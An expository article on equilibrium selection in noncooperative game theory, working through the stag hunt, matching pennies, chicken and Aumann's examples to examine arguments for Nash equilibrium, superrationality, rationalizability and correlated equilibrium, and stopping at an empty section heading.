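# Equilibrium selection and the exclusion of non-equilibrium joint strategies in noncooperative game theory

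## Games, joint strategies and what an equilibrium concept claims

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each person's decision depends on what other people decide, such as two firms setting prices, drivers choosing a route, or states deciding whether to arm. Noncooperative game theory deals with cases in which no outside party, such as a court or referee, can hold the participants, called players, to an agreement. The players may still be on good terms and end up helping one another.

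*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), the founding paper of the field, defines a noncooperative game more strictly, as one in which each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. In a cooperative game, players can form coalitions that an umpire will enforce. Later writers mostly allow communication. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines a game as noncooperative if it has no external mechanism for enforcing agreements or commitments, so a promise is credible only if the player who made it will want to keep it when the time comes.

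The usual way to analyse a noncooperative game is to choose an equilibrium concept, keep the combinations of strategies that satisfy it and discard the rest. *A Predictive Theory of Games* (Wolpert, 2018) describes conventional theory as treating the discarded combinations as impossible. Explaining what this strong claim means, and what could justify it, requires some definitions.

### The parts of a game

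A finite game consists of a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, without knowing what the others have chosen. Payoffs measure preference, not money, so they already include any concern a player has for the others' welfare. They also reflect the player's attitude to risk. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a player ranks lotteries over outcomes consistently enough, the analyst can assign numbers to the outcomes alone and assume that the player prefers the lottery with the higher expected number (Hillas and Kohlberg 1996, *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*).

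A player's strategy may be pure, meaning a single action, or mixed, meaning a probability distribution over the available actions. A joint strategy, also called a strategy profile, lists one strategy for each player. A player's expected payoff from a joint strategy is the sum of that player's payoffs from every combination of actions, each weighted by the combination's probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities with which each player chooses their action.

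Mixed strategies have two interpretations. In the first, the player actually randomises, by tossing a coin or spinning a wheel. Van Damme finds this hard to accept for important decisions, and points out that a player who is willing to mix does equally well with any action in the mixture, so has no reason of their own to randomise. In the second, the probabilities describe what the other players believe. The economist John Harsanyi made this precise in 1973. If each player has a little private information about their own payoffs, each has a definite best action, but the others cannot predict it. The probabilities they assign to that player's actions are nearly the same as those in the mixed strategy of the original game.

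A strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies if no alternative gives the player a higher expected payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy made up entirely of best replies. In symbols, write s for the joint strategy, sᵢ for player i's part in it, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's part and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

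uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

If every player would lose by any change made alone, the equilibrium is strict.

### The stag hunt and matching pennies

Two hunters must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or hares. Catching the stag takes both of them. A hunter can catch hares alone, and does slightly better when the other hunts the stag. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

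| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are four pure joint strategies. If both players choose stag, each gets 4 and would get 3 by switching alone, so this is a strict equilibrium. If both choose hare, each gets 2 and would get 0 by switching alone, so this is also a strict equilibrium. If the row player chooses stag and the column player chooses hare, the row player gets 0 and would get 2 by switching alone, while the column player gets 3 and would get 4. Both would gain by switching, though a gain for either one is enough to rule out an equilibrium. If the row player chooses hare and the column player chooses stag, the result is the same with the roles exchanged.

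The hare pair is an equilibrium even though both hunters would prefer the stag pair, because the definition considers only changes by one player at a time. This is natural where nobody can enforce a joint move. *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) defines a stricter concept, the k-lateral equilibrium, in which no member of any group of k players could gain if the whole group changed its strategies together. Of the two pairs, only the stag pair meets this definition when k = 2. But k-lateral equilibria become rarer as k rises, and many games have none.

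The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Let p be the probability that the other hunter chooses stag. Choosing stag then has an expected payoff of 4p, and choosing hare has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. A hunter will mix only if the two are equal:

4p = 2 + p, so p = 2/3.

If each hunter chooses stag with probability 2/3, each is indifferent between stag and hare, so neither can gain by changing, and each has an expected payoff of 8/3. They choose independently, so both hunt stag with probability 4/9, both hunt hares with probability 1/9, and one waits for the stag alone with probability 4/9.

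Some games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they differ. The loser would always have won by showing the other side, so no pure joint strategy is an equilibrium. If each player shows heads with probability 1/2, both actions have an expected payoff of 0 against the other player's strategy, so neither player can do better by switching. This is the only equilibrium. For example, if the second player showed heads 60 per cent of the time, the first player's best reply would be to show heads always, and the second would then want to show tails always.

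An equilibrium like this does not help a player decide which side to show. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that it should not, because if reasoning led to a definite choice, the opponent could reproduce the reasoning and exploit it.

A solution concept maps each game, specified by its players, actions and payoffs, to the set of joint strategies that count as solutions. Game theorists usually want this set to be nonempty for every game. Nash equilibrium is a solution concept, and Nash's existence theorem shows that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Pure Nash equilibrium is also a solution concept, but it returns the empty set for matching pennies.

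### How much the concept excludes

The joint strategies of the stag hunt form a square, with one player's probability of choosing stag along one side and the other player's along the other. Only three points in the square are equilibria, namely (1, 1), (0, 0) and (2/3, 2/3). Van Damme describes two results from the early 1970s that apply to almost all finite games. Harsanyi showed that such games have finitely many equilibria, and Robert Wilson, Joachim Rosenmüller and Harsanyi showed that the number is odd. Finitely many points in a continuum have measure zero, so a joint strategy picked at random from the whole space would be an equilibrium with probability zero.

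"Almost all" allows for exceptions. One of Nash's examples is a game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. Neither player can gain by switching strategies, so every joint strategy is an equilibrium and the concept excludes nothing. But such cases depend on exact ties between payoffs, and a small random change to the payoffs breaks those ties.

The exclusion is also all-or-nothing. Suppose both hunters choose stag 99 per cent of the time. Each could gain about 0.01 by always choosing stag, so this joint strategy is excluded just as fully as the one in which only one hunter chooses stag and could gain 2 by switching to hare.

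An equilibrium concept can exclude a joint strategy without excluding the outcomes that strategy produces. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, one hunter fairly often goes after the stag alone, and in the equilibrium of matching pennies, all four combinations of coins turn up equally often. An observer therefore cannot tell from a single round of either game whether the players were in equilibrium, and would need to see many rounds or have some knowledge of what the players believed.

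### How common several equilibria are

Games with more than one equilibrium are very common, though how common depends on what one counts and over which games. In one ordinary example, two players each name one of n options, and both get 1 if they name the same option and 0 otherwise. According to Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, this game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of options over which both players might spread their choices evenly. With ten options, that makes 1,023. Mathematicians have built games of the same size with even more equilibria, but Ickstadt and colleagues think these are unlikely to arise in practice because they need extremely precise payoffs.

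Another approach is to draw the payoffs at random. If they are independent and ties have probability zero, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players or actions grows, a result that *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) credits to Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini. So about 37 per cent of large games of this kind have no pure equilibrium, 37 per cent have exactly one, and 26 per cent have two or more. For games with two actions per player, *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) proves that the expected number is exactly 1 without ties, but grows without limit as players are added when ties have positive probability.

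These figures leave out mixed equilibria, which are far more numerous in large games. In *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, Berg and Weigt estimated how the number of equilibria of all kinds in a large random two-player game depends on how closely the players' payoffs agree. There is a single equilibrium when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The number rises as the players' interests align, and when their payoffs are always identical it grows roughly as e^(0.36N), where N is the number of actions each player has. The formula gives several hundred equilibria for N = 18, the size at which they checked their estimates by listing every equilibrium.

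These numbers don't describe the games people actually play, whose payoffs are not independent draws from a normal distribution. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. There are more equilibria when the players want the same things, even though one might have expected agreement to be easiest in that case.

### Three readings of "impossible"

When a game theorist sets aside the non-equilibria, the claim might be about reason, about behaviour or about method.

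On the normative reading, no sound theory of rational play could recommend a joint strategy that is not an equilibrium. If a theorist publicly advised one hunter to choose stag and the other to choose hare, each hunter, expecting the other to comply, would do better to ignore the advice. Van Damme concludes that a satisfactory theory of how to play must prescribe a Nash equilibrium in every game, and Nash thought so too, for his own reasons.

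The predictive reading is that non-equilibria will not occur. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* states as the field's "central dogma" that rational players will always play a Nash equilibrium. This is a factual claim, at least once someone specifies which people count as rational enough, and it is much easier to refute, because one hunter who misjudges the other is enough to do so.

The exclusion of other joint strategies can also be read as a convention that the analyst adopts to get on with the work. An economist comparing two sets of auction rules may compute the equilibrium bids under each without believing that real bidders will offer exactly those amounts. On this reading, the exclusion is more or less useful rather than true or false. Its usefulness still depends on how people behave, because the comparison would be worth very little if real bidders came no closer to equilibrium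 than to any other joint strategy.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* separates the normative question of whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from the predictive question of whether the theory can predict what people do. Other writers combine them. *Game theory What it reveals about what is wrong with mainstream economics* (2020), for example, presents the standard view as being that rational people "will/should" play a Nash equilibrium strategy. The distinction matters because laboratory subjects who don't play the equilibrium are evidence against the prediction but not against the advice, since they may simply have played badly. And a proof about ideal reasoners doesn't predict what commuters will do without a further argument that commuters reason, learn or otherwise end up behaving in the same way.

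### Exclusion and selection

Two questions recur throughout the subject: why anyone should exclude the non-equilibria, in any of the three senses, and which equilibrium to select when several remain, and on what grounds. Samuelson (2017), in *Game theory in economics and beyond*, still listed multiple equilibria among the field's continuing problems.

Nash recognized the difficulty in 1951 and called a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any player can swap their part in one equilibrium for their part in another and the result is still an equilibrium. The stag hunt has three equilibria but no solution under this definition, because combining one hunter's strategy from the stag equilibrium with the other's from the hare equilibrium does not produce an equilibrium.

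One of the paper's unsolvable examples has two pure equilibria, one paying the players 1 and 2 and the other paying them 2 and 1, so neither is better for both. Nash noted that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the first. Nothing in the definition of equilibrium accounts for this, but the payoffs may explain it. A player who deviates alone from the first equilibrium loses 5 or 6, depending on the player, while one who deviates alone from the second loses 3 or 2. Game theorists later based a selection criterion, risk dominance, on such comparisons. Others have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by adding requirements to the definition, called refinements. But most refinements do not rule out strict equilibria, and the stag and hare equilibria are both strict.

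The two questions are harder to separate when people play a game than when theorists analyze it. Suppose one hunter expects the stag equilibrium and the other expects the hare equilibrium, each for sensible reasons. Each then chooses a best reply to what they expect, so one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, which is one of the joint strategies that the equilibrium concept rules out.

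## The argument that a known theory of rational play must recommend an equilibrium

The hunters in the last example have sensible but different expectations. The oldest argument for excluding non-equilibria rests on the assumption that there is a correct theory of rational play and that both players know it, which would make their expectations agree. We can then ask what such a theory could recommend.

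Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced this way of reasoning in section 17.3 of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Van Damme calls it indirect because the analyst assumes that a satisfactory theory exists and deduces what it must contain, rather than constructing one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted the resulting solution only for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They thought that in other games nobody could ignore coalitions or payments made outside the rules. Nash treated games without enforceable agreements as a separate class and applied the argument to all of them.

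His version takes up a single sentence of his 1950 doctoral thesis. As Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, point out, it appears in none of his other publications. The thesis also offers a second interpretation of equilibrium, in which large populations of players learn from experience. Taken apart, the argument about rational players has four premises:

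1. There is a satisfactory theory of rational play for the game.
2. The theory recommends exactly one strategy, pure or mixed, to each player.
3. Every player knows the game and knows what the theory recommends to everyone.
4. This knowledge gives no player a reason to depart from the recommendation.

Suppose the theory recommends the joint strategy s. Player i knows this and expects the others to play s₋ᵢ. If some other strategy tᵢ gave player i a higher expected payoff against s₋ᵢ, player i would have a reason to use it, which contradicts the last premise. Therefore sᵢ is a best reply to s₋ᵢ. The same is true of every player, so s is a Nash equilibrium.

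For example, suppose the theory recommended that both hunters choose stag with probability 0.9. A hunter who expects this of the other gets 3.6 on average from stag and 2.9 from hare, and so has a reason to always choose stag. Both hunters would do this, so their knowledge of the theory would make its prediction wrong. Van Damme, in his contribution to Kuhn and colleagues, calls such a theory "self-destroying".

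A recommendation must be an equilibrium, but it doesn't follow that every equilibrium would make a good recommendation. The argument also doesn't prove that a satisfactory theory exists. Nash's existence theorem removes one obstacle, since a game without any equilibrium could not have such a theory.

In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) restate the argument in terms of advice to all the players at once, like the theorist's public advice to the two hunters. The argument doesn't apply to advice given to one player in private. A consultant who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare should advise hare, which has an average payoff of 2.5, compared with 2 for stag. This advice is reasonable even if the other hunter has already set off after the stag.

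### Why the recommendation has to be unique

The argument depends most on the premise of uniqueness. Suppose a theory of the stag hunt counts both actions as rational. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with a probability above 2/3 chooses stag, and a more doubtful hunter chooses hare. Both hunters know the theory, and neither has a reason to do anything it forbids. The other three premises hold, yet one hunter may choose stag while the other chooses hare. Van Damme shows that if the theory may recommend sets of actions, the argument leads to rationalizability, a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium.

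A theory that permits two actions may still be complete, because what a player should do may depend on their beliefs about the other player, and sensible people may differ in those beliefs. A defender of uniqueness can answer that players in an idealised game know only the actions and the payoffs, so they have no evidence to disagree about. This is a fair point about idealised games, but it requires the payoffs to determine what each player should believe, and it is far from obvious how the payoffs of the stag hunt would do that.

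### The authoritative book and transparency of reason

Several writers have tried to make the premises more natural. Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, traces one version to Ken Binmore, who discussed an authoritative book on game theory that all the players consult.

The book illustrates how the players could know the theory, but not how its author chose the recommendation. Suppose the author had tossed a coin to decide what to recommend in the stag hunt and written "stag". Every reader who expected the others to follow the book would have as good a reason to comply as if the author had found a proof. The players would then reach an equilibrium because they shared a book, and readers of a different printing might have equally good reason to choose hare.

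A version of the argument called transparency of reason, which Bonanno credits to Bacharach and Bjerring, does not need the book. If reason requires the row player to choose a certain strategy, the column player can repeat the reasoning, predict the choice and select a best reply. The row player can predict the column player's choice in the same way, so each chooses a best reply to what the other actually does.

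The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal version of this idea by Jacobsen (1996). A player imagines being in both positions, behaves rationally in both, and assumes that the opponent is similar enough to choose whatever the player would choose in the opponent's place. Jacobsen proved that the player's strategy and their conjecture about the opponent then form a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium is in one player's mind, so two hunters who both reason this way may settle on different equilibria, one on the stag pair and the other on the hare pair.

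Isaac Levi raised a different difficulty in 1997. To work out what the other hunter will do, a hunter must consider what the other expects, and so must predict their own choice while still making it. Levi held that deliberation excludes this, because there is nothing to deliberate about if the answer is already known. The best reply is probably that the hunter doesn't need to predict anything. They can check each pair of choices to see whether both players could stick to it, without first believing that the pair will be played. However, this procedure finds all three equilibria of the stag hunt, so it cannot provide the unique solution the argument requires.

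In 2000 the philosopher Mathias Risse reviewed the usual arguments for Nash equilibrium in one-off games, including transparency of reason. Frahm (2015), in *Rationality and Best Response*, quotes his verdict that they "either fail entirely or have a very limited scope". For transparency of reason, limited scope seems the fairer description. Suppose that only the row player gets 5 instead of 3 for catching hares while the other hunts the stag. Hare is now better for the row player whatever the column player does. By transparency of reason, the column player can see this and will choose hare too, so each player has only one rational action. In the original stag hunt, neither player has an action that is better whatever the other does, so this reasoning cannot start.

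Whether shared reasoning leads to an equilibrium also depends on how one formalises it. Bonanno defined a rational solution as a set of strategies that follows logically from the description of a game and the assumption that everyone is rational. Players who start from the same assumptions and reason in the same way must reach the same conclusion. Yet in some games with successive moves, he found rational solutions that are not Nash equilibria. They arise because he treated a strategy as a statement of the form "if I have to move, I will do this", which standard logic counts as true whenever the player never has to move. In the class of games he could solve, every rational solution still leads to the same actual moves as an equilibrium. But the example shows that the result depends heavily on what one assumes would happen if a player acted differently.

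### Agreements that enforce themselves

A third defence, which Bonanno associates with David Kreps, supposes that the players discuss the game, agree on a joint strategy and then act separately. Only an equilibrium is self-enforcing in the sense that Holt and Roth describe, which is that each player has an interest in following the agreement if the others do. The agreement also supplies uniqueness, because the players have settled on one joint strategy. But this defence applies only to players who can talk, and Nash's 1951 definition of a noncooperative game excluded communication.

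Risse argued that an agreement can be self-enforcing without being an equilibrium. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example, a game with the following payoffs. The actions might be called pressing a claim and yielding.

| | Press | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Yield** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both players agree to yield. This is not an equilibrium, because either could get 4 instead of 3 by pressing. But each may realize that the other faces the same temptation, and that if both press, both will get nothing. Yielding guarantees at least 2. Risse thought that this security, together with their agreement, could give both players enough reason to keep their word.

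Let q be the probability a player assigns to the other keeping the agreement. Yielding has an expected payoff of 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, and pressing has an expected payoff of 4q, so yielding is better only if q is less than 2/3. A player therefore has a reason to keep this agreement only while their confidence that the other will keep it is below that level. A defender can reply that an agreement should count as self-enforcing only if confidence in it makes people want to keep it. That seems right, and Risse's example fails the test. But the example does count against the stronger claim that rational players would never both yield. If each thinks the other equally likely to press or yield, yielding is rational for both, even though each underestimates how likely the other is to yield.

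Mixed equilibria raise a separate problem. Suppose the hunters agree to play the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, in which each rolls a die and hunts hares on a five or a six. Both actions then give each hunter the same expected payoff, so neither has a reason to keep the agreement or to break it.

### Aumann's objection

Risse gives an example of an agreement that players might keep even though it is not an equilibrium. The economist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that players might also break an agreement that is an equilibrium. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) gives the payoffs of Aumann's game.

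| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

The A pair and the B pair are both strict equilibria, and the B pair is better for both players. Suppose they agree to play B. A player who intends to keep the agreement wants the other to play B, because the payoff is then 9 instead of 0. But a player who secretly intends to play A also wants the other to play B, because the payoff is then 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of player would agree to B, so the agreement, in Aumann's words, "conveys no information about what the players will do".

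The lack of information matters because B is risky. It is the better choice only if a player thinks the other will choose it with probability above 7/8. On Aumann's argument, a player who was less confident than that before the conversation has no reason to be more confident after it.

The stag hunt has the same structure. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 otherwise, so even a hunter who does not intend to hunt the stag would like to persuade the other to do so. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, however, a hunter who goes after hares gets the same payoff whatever the other does. That hunter gains nothing from falsely promising to hunt the stag, so Aumann's argument no longer applies.

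Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if people decide what to do before deciding what to say, but less clearly so if they choose their message first. Charness points out that one can also ask whether a player who expected to be believed would want to tell the truth. In Aumann's game they would, since B yields 9 against someone who believes the promise and A yields only 8. Players therefore have a reason to keep their promises if they expect others to believe them, but if they expect disbelief, their promises carry no information. Both patterns are consistent, so the players face a second equilibrium selection problem, over what their messages mean. In Charness's experiment, most pairs reached the better equilibrium when one player could send a message before acting.

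In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave weight to payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In 1995 Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to drop payoff dominance and use only risk dominance.

None of this refutes the indirect argument, which concludes only that a recommendation must be an equilibrium. Aumann argues that being an equilibrium may not be enough, even when the players have agreed on it and it is the best outcome for both.

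### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the idea of shared reasoning to reach a conclusion opposite to Nash's. His argument is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt becomes one if a hunter who catches hares while the other hunts the stag gets 5 instead of 3. Hare is then better whatever the other hunter does, because it gives 5 instead of 4 if the other chooses stag, and 2 instead of 0 if the other chooses hare. The only equilibrium is for both to choose hare, which gives them 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both chose stag. Because the game has only one equilibrium, uniqueness is not a problem for the indirect argument.

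Hofstadter argued in 1983 that if reason dictates an answer, all ideal reasoners will find the same one. The hunters are in identical positions, so they will either both choose stag or both choose hare. Once they realise this, they need only compare a payoff of 4 with a payoff of 2, and they choose stag. He called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

Nash and Hofstadter both assume that there is one rational answer and that everyone can find it, but they differ over how a player should evaluate an alternative. Nash keeps one hunter's strategy fixed while the other considers switching to hare. For Hofstadter, one hunter cannot switch alone, because any reasoning that led one to switch would lead the other to switch too.

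Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends the idea to games in which the players' positions differ. He assumes that players are rational and predict one another correctly, and that both would remain true if they chose differently. To find the solution, one works out the payoff each player can guarantee, removes every joint strategy that gives any player less than that, and repeats with what is left. In the prisoner's dilemma above, choosing hare guarantees 2, which removes the two pairs in which one hunter gets 0. Stag now occurs only with stag, so choosing it guarantees 4, which removes the pair in which both choose hare. The procedure gives the same result in the original stag hunt.

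Fourny proves that a game has at most one such solution and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But some games, including Risse's, have no solution. In Risse's game, the first round removes the pair in which both press. Pressing then guarantees either player 4, but no remaining pair gives 4 to both, so every remaining pair is removed too. Hofstadter's simpler rule for symmetric games would have both players yield, which is the agreement Risse defended.

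The standard reply to superrationality is that neither hunter's choice causally affects the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hunter gains 1 or 2 by switching from stag to hare, whatever the other has decided. Both hunters may well reach the same conclusion, but they would also do so if the conclusion were hare. Similar reasoning explains why their choices match, but it doesn't give either hunter control over both.

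Frahm rejects this reply. He argues that nobody in a simultaneous game can respond to a choice after seeing it, and that there is no theoretical basis for assuming the others would hold their strategies fixed. He replaces that assumption with a function that maps each strategy a player might choose to the strategies the others would choose in that case, and he assumes that the player knows this function. This is a demanding assumption. A hunter would have to know both what the other hunter will do and how the other's choice would differ if their own did, even though nothing connects the two decisions.

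The dispute is about decision theory. Suppose a hunter treats their own choice as evidence about the other's and thinks the two will match with probability r. In the prisoner's dilemma, stag then has an expected value of 4r and hare 2r + 5(1 − r), so stag is better if r is above 5/7, even if the hunters are not perfect copies of each other. On the causal reply, a hunter counts only the effects of their own choice and so chooses hare, however high r is. Fourny suggests that his assumptions suit machines that know one another's code. If a program can read another's code and react to it, the causal reply fails, because a change to one program may change what the other does. For two people deciding separately, the causal reply seems stronger, but it adds a fifth premise to Nash's argument, that each player should treat the others' strategies as fixed when considering a change to their own.

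### Where several equilibria remain

Even with that premise, the argument cannot settle what to do in the stag hunt, because neither player has a reason to depart from the stag pair, the hare pair or the mixed pair. Van Damme asks how a rational prediction can be unique if a game has several equilibria, and concludes that Nash's argument seems to make sense only if the theory selects one equilibrium in every game.

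Nash met the same difficulty in his work on bargaining. In one of his models, two players each state a demand and receive it if the two demands are compatible. Every efficient pair of demands is an equilibrium. Kuhn and colleagues recount that he wrote of escaping "this troublesome non-uniqueness" and did so with a further argument about how each equilibrium behaves under small changes to the game. He could not have singled out one equilibrium from the four premises, since every efficient pair satisfies the last of them.

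A theory of selection therefore has to come first. Until the hunters know which equilibrium the theory recommends, neither can use it to predict the other's strategy and choose a best reply.

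## What players must know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium

Nash's argument assumes a theory from which the players know what everyone will do. Epistemic game theory, which developed in the 1980s, drops this assumption and studies which joint strategies are compatible with what the players know and believe about one another. Each player treats the others' choices like any other uncertain event and has a probabilistic belief about them, called a conjecture. A player is rational if their action has the highest expected payoff given that conjecture.

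A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### Common knowledge of rationality

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which actions players might choose if only the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge. A rational player chooses only actions that are best replies to some conjecture about what the others will do, so everyone can rule out the rest. Nobody then has reason to expect the excluded actions, which may leave other actions without a conjecture to support them. The players rule those out too, and repeat the process until no more actions can be excluded. The remaining actions are called rationalizable.

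If the row player alone gets 5 instead of 3 for catching hares while the other hunts the stag, the procedure leaves only the hare pair, as transparency of reason did. In the original stag hunt it removes nothing, because stag is the best reply for a hunter who is confident that the other will choose stag, and hare is the best reply for one who doubts it. All four pairs of actions remain possible, including the one in which the row player hunts the stag and the column player hunts hares. The row player may expect the column player to choose stag, believe that the column player expects the same in return, and so on at every level. The column player may have the same pattern of beliefs about hare. Both players have reasoned correctly and chosen a best reply to their conjectures, but the conjectures are wrong.

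This can happen even if a game has only one equilibrium. In an example of Bernheim's, players A and B have four strategies each, and the only equilibrium is for both to play their second strategy, which gives each of them 3. But A can justify playing the first strategy by expecting B to play the third. B would play the third if B expected A to play the third, A would play the third if A expected B to play the first, and B would play the first if B expected A to play the first. This chain ends where it began, so it can repeat forever, and all the strategies in it are rationalizable. If both players used only their first and third strategies and were equally good at outguessing each other, each would get 3.5 on average, more than in the equilibrium.

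Bernheim concluded that Nash equilibrium depends on restrictions on what players expect. These restrictions may be plausible in a particular game, but rationality does not require them. He wrote that whether someone plays the equilibrium strategy or tries to outsmart an opponent who is expected to play it is a question "of psychology, not rationality".

If players may believe that their opponents' choices are correlated, every combination of surviving strategies is compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality, given suitable beliefs. Excluding any of these combinations therefore requires further assumptions about what the players believe. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) extends the compatibility result to games with infinitely many strategies, although the most general version needs an axiom beyond the usual ones of set theory.

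### A common prior and correlated equilibrium

A further assumption is that the players have a common prior, which means that all their beliefs come from a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything the players might be uncertain about, including what each of them does. Players with a common prior disagree only because they have learned different things.

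Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that if the players have a common prior and are rational in every state, the probabilities of their joint actions form a correlated equilibrium. To see what this means, imagine a device that draws a joint action from a distribution everyone knows and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. In symbols, let p be the distribution. For every player i, every action aᵢ that the device may suggest and every alternative bᵢ,

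Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the other players' possible actions a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the device draws each player's action independently.

Aumann illustrates the difference with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

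Suppose the device never tells both drivers to go straight, and picks each of the other three pairs of instructions with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other has heard "swerve", and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word, and so expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from going straight. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' actions are not independent. Drawing lots among the Nash equilibria couldn't give both drivers 5, because their payoffs add up to only 9 in each pure equilibrium and 9⅓ in the mixed one.

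The theorem doesn't require an actual device, because the players' private information has the same effect. The proof is that a rational player cannot expect to gain by switching, given the information that led to their choice, and this remains true on average over all the states in which the player makes that choice, as the inequality requires. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise among rational players with a common prior. *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves a version of the correspondence for games with infinitely many strategies.

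In the stag hunt, the inequalities require that, compared with either mismatched pair, the stag pair be at least twice as likely and the hare pair at least half as likely. The hunters therefore choose different actions with probability at most 4/9, the same probability as in the mixed equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality alone sets no such limit. Even with a common prior, one hunter may still wait for the stag alone on a particular day.

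The averaging step in the proof assumes that players know their own beliefs. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives an example in which the theorem fails because one player doesn't. Three states are equally likely. The row player always knows the state, and chooses up in the first and third and down in the second. The column player recognises the second state, but cannot tell the first from the second when the state is the first, or the third from the second when it is the third. Left gives the column player 0 against up and 3 against down, while right gives 2 against up and 0 against down.

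In the first and third states, the column player thinks up and down are equally likely and chooses left, which has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for right. Left is also best in the second state, so the column player always chooses it. But the row player chooses up two times out of three, so right would have an average payoff of 4/3, compared with only 1 for left. The column player would avoid the mistake by noticing that they would be certain of the second state if it had occurred.

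### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann acknowledged that the common prior was the one part of his model that did not follow automatically from treating the players as Bayesians, who assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about. He defended it by arguing that probabilities should depend on information in a way that tastes need not. We can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what our own tastes should be. He argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

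He also argued that very little can be concluded without the assumption. The numbers in this table are what the row player wins and the column player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only equilibrium is top and left. But suppose each player takes one of their other two actions. Whichever they take, the row player thinks the result will be 9 with probability 2/3, and the column player thinks it will be −9 with probability 2/3. Each expects to win 3 from the other, and neither can do better by switching. They are in effect betting against each other, which Aumann thought rational people with the same information would not do.

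The conclusions are weak without a common prior, but this does not show that players have one. Aumann builds on the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which allows each person to have their own prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence "purely formal" and argues that it is hard to give the assumption any substantive meaning.

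The problem is clearest when strangers meet once. Two hunters who have never met had no earlier stage at which they shared the same information and agreed on the probability of each choice. Some later writers avoid this problem by treating the common prior as a condition on present beliefs, which must be consistent with having come from a single distribution. This gives the assumption a clear meaning, but it does not explain why strangers' beliefs should satisfy it. Aumann's defence also requires the same information to lead everyone to the same probabilities, but the payoffs of the stag hunt do not seem to determine how likely a stranger is to choose stag. The defence is more convincing if both hunters have seen many others in the same situation, because they can then base their beliefs on the same record.

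### When two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium

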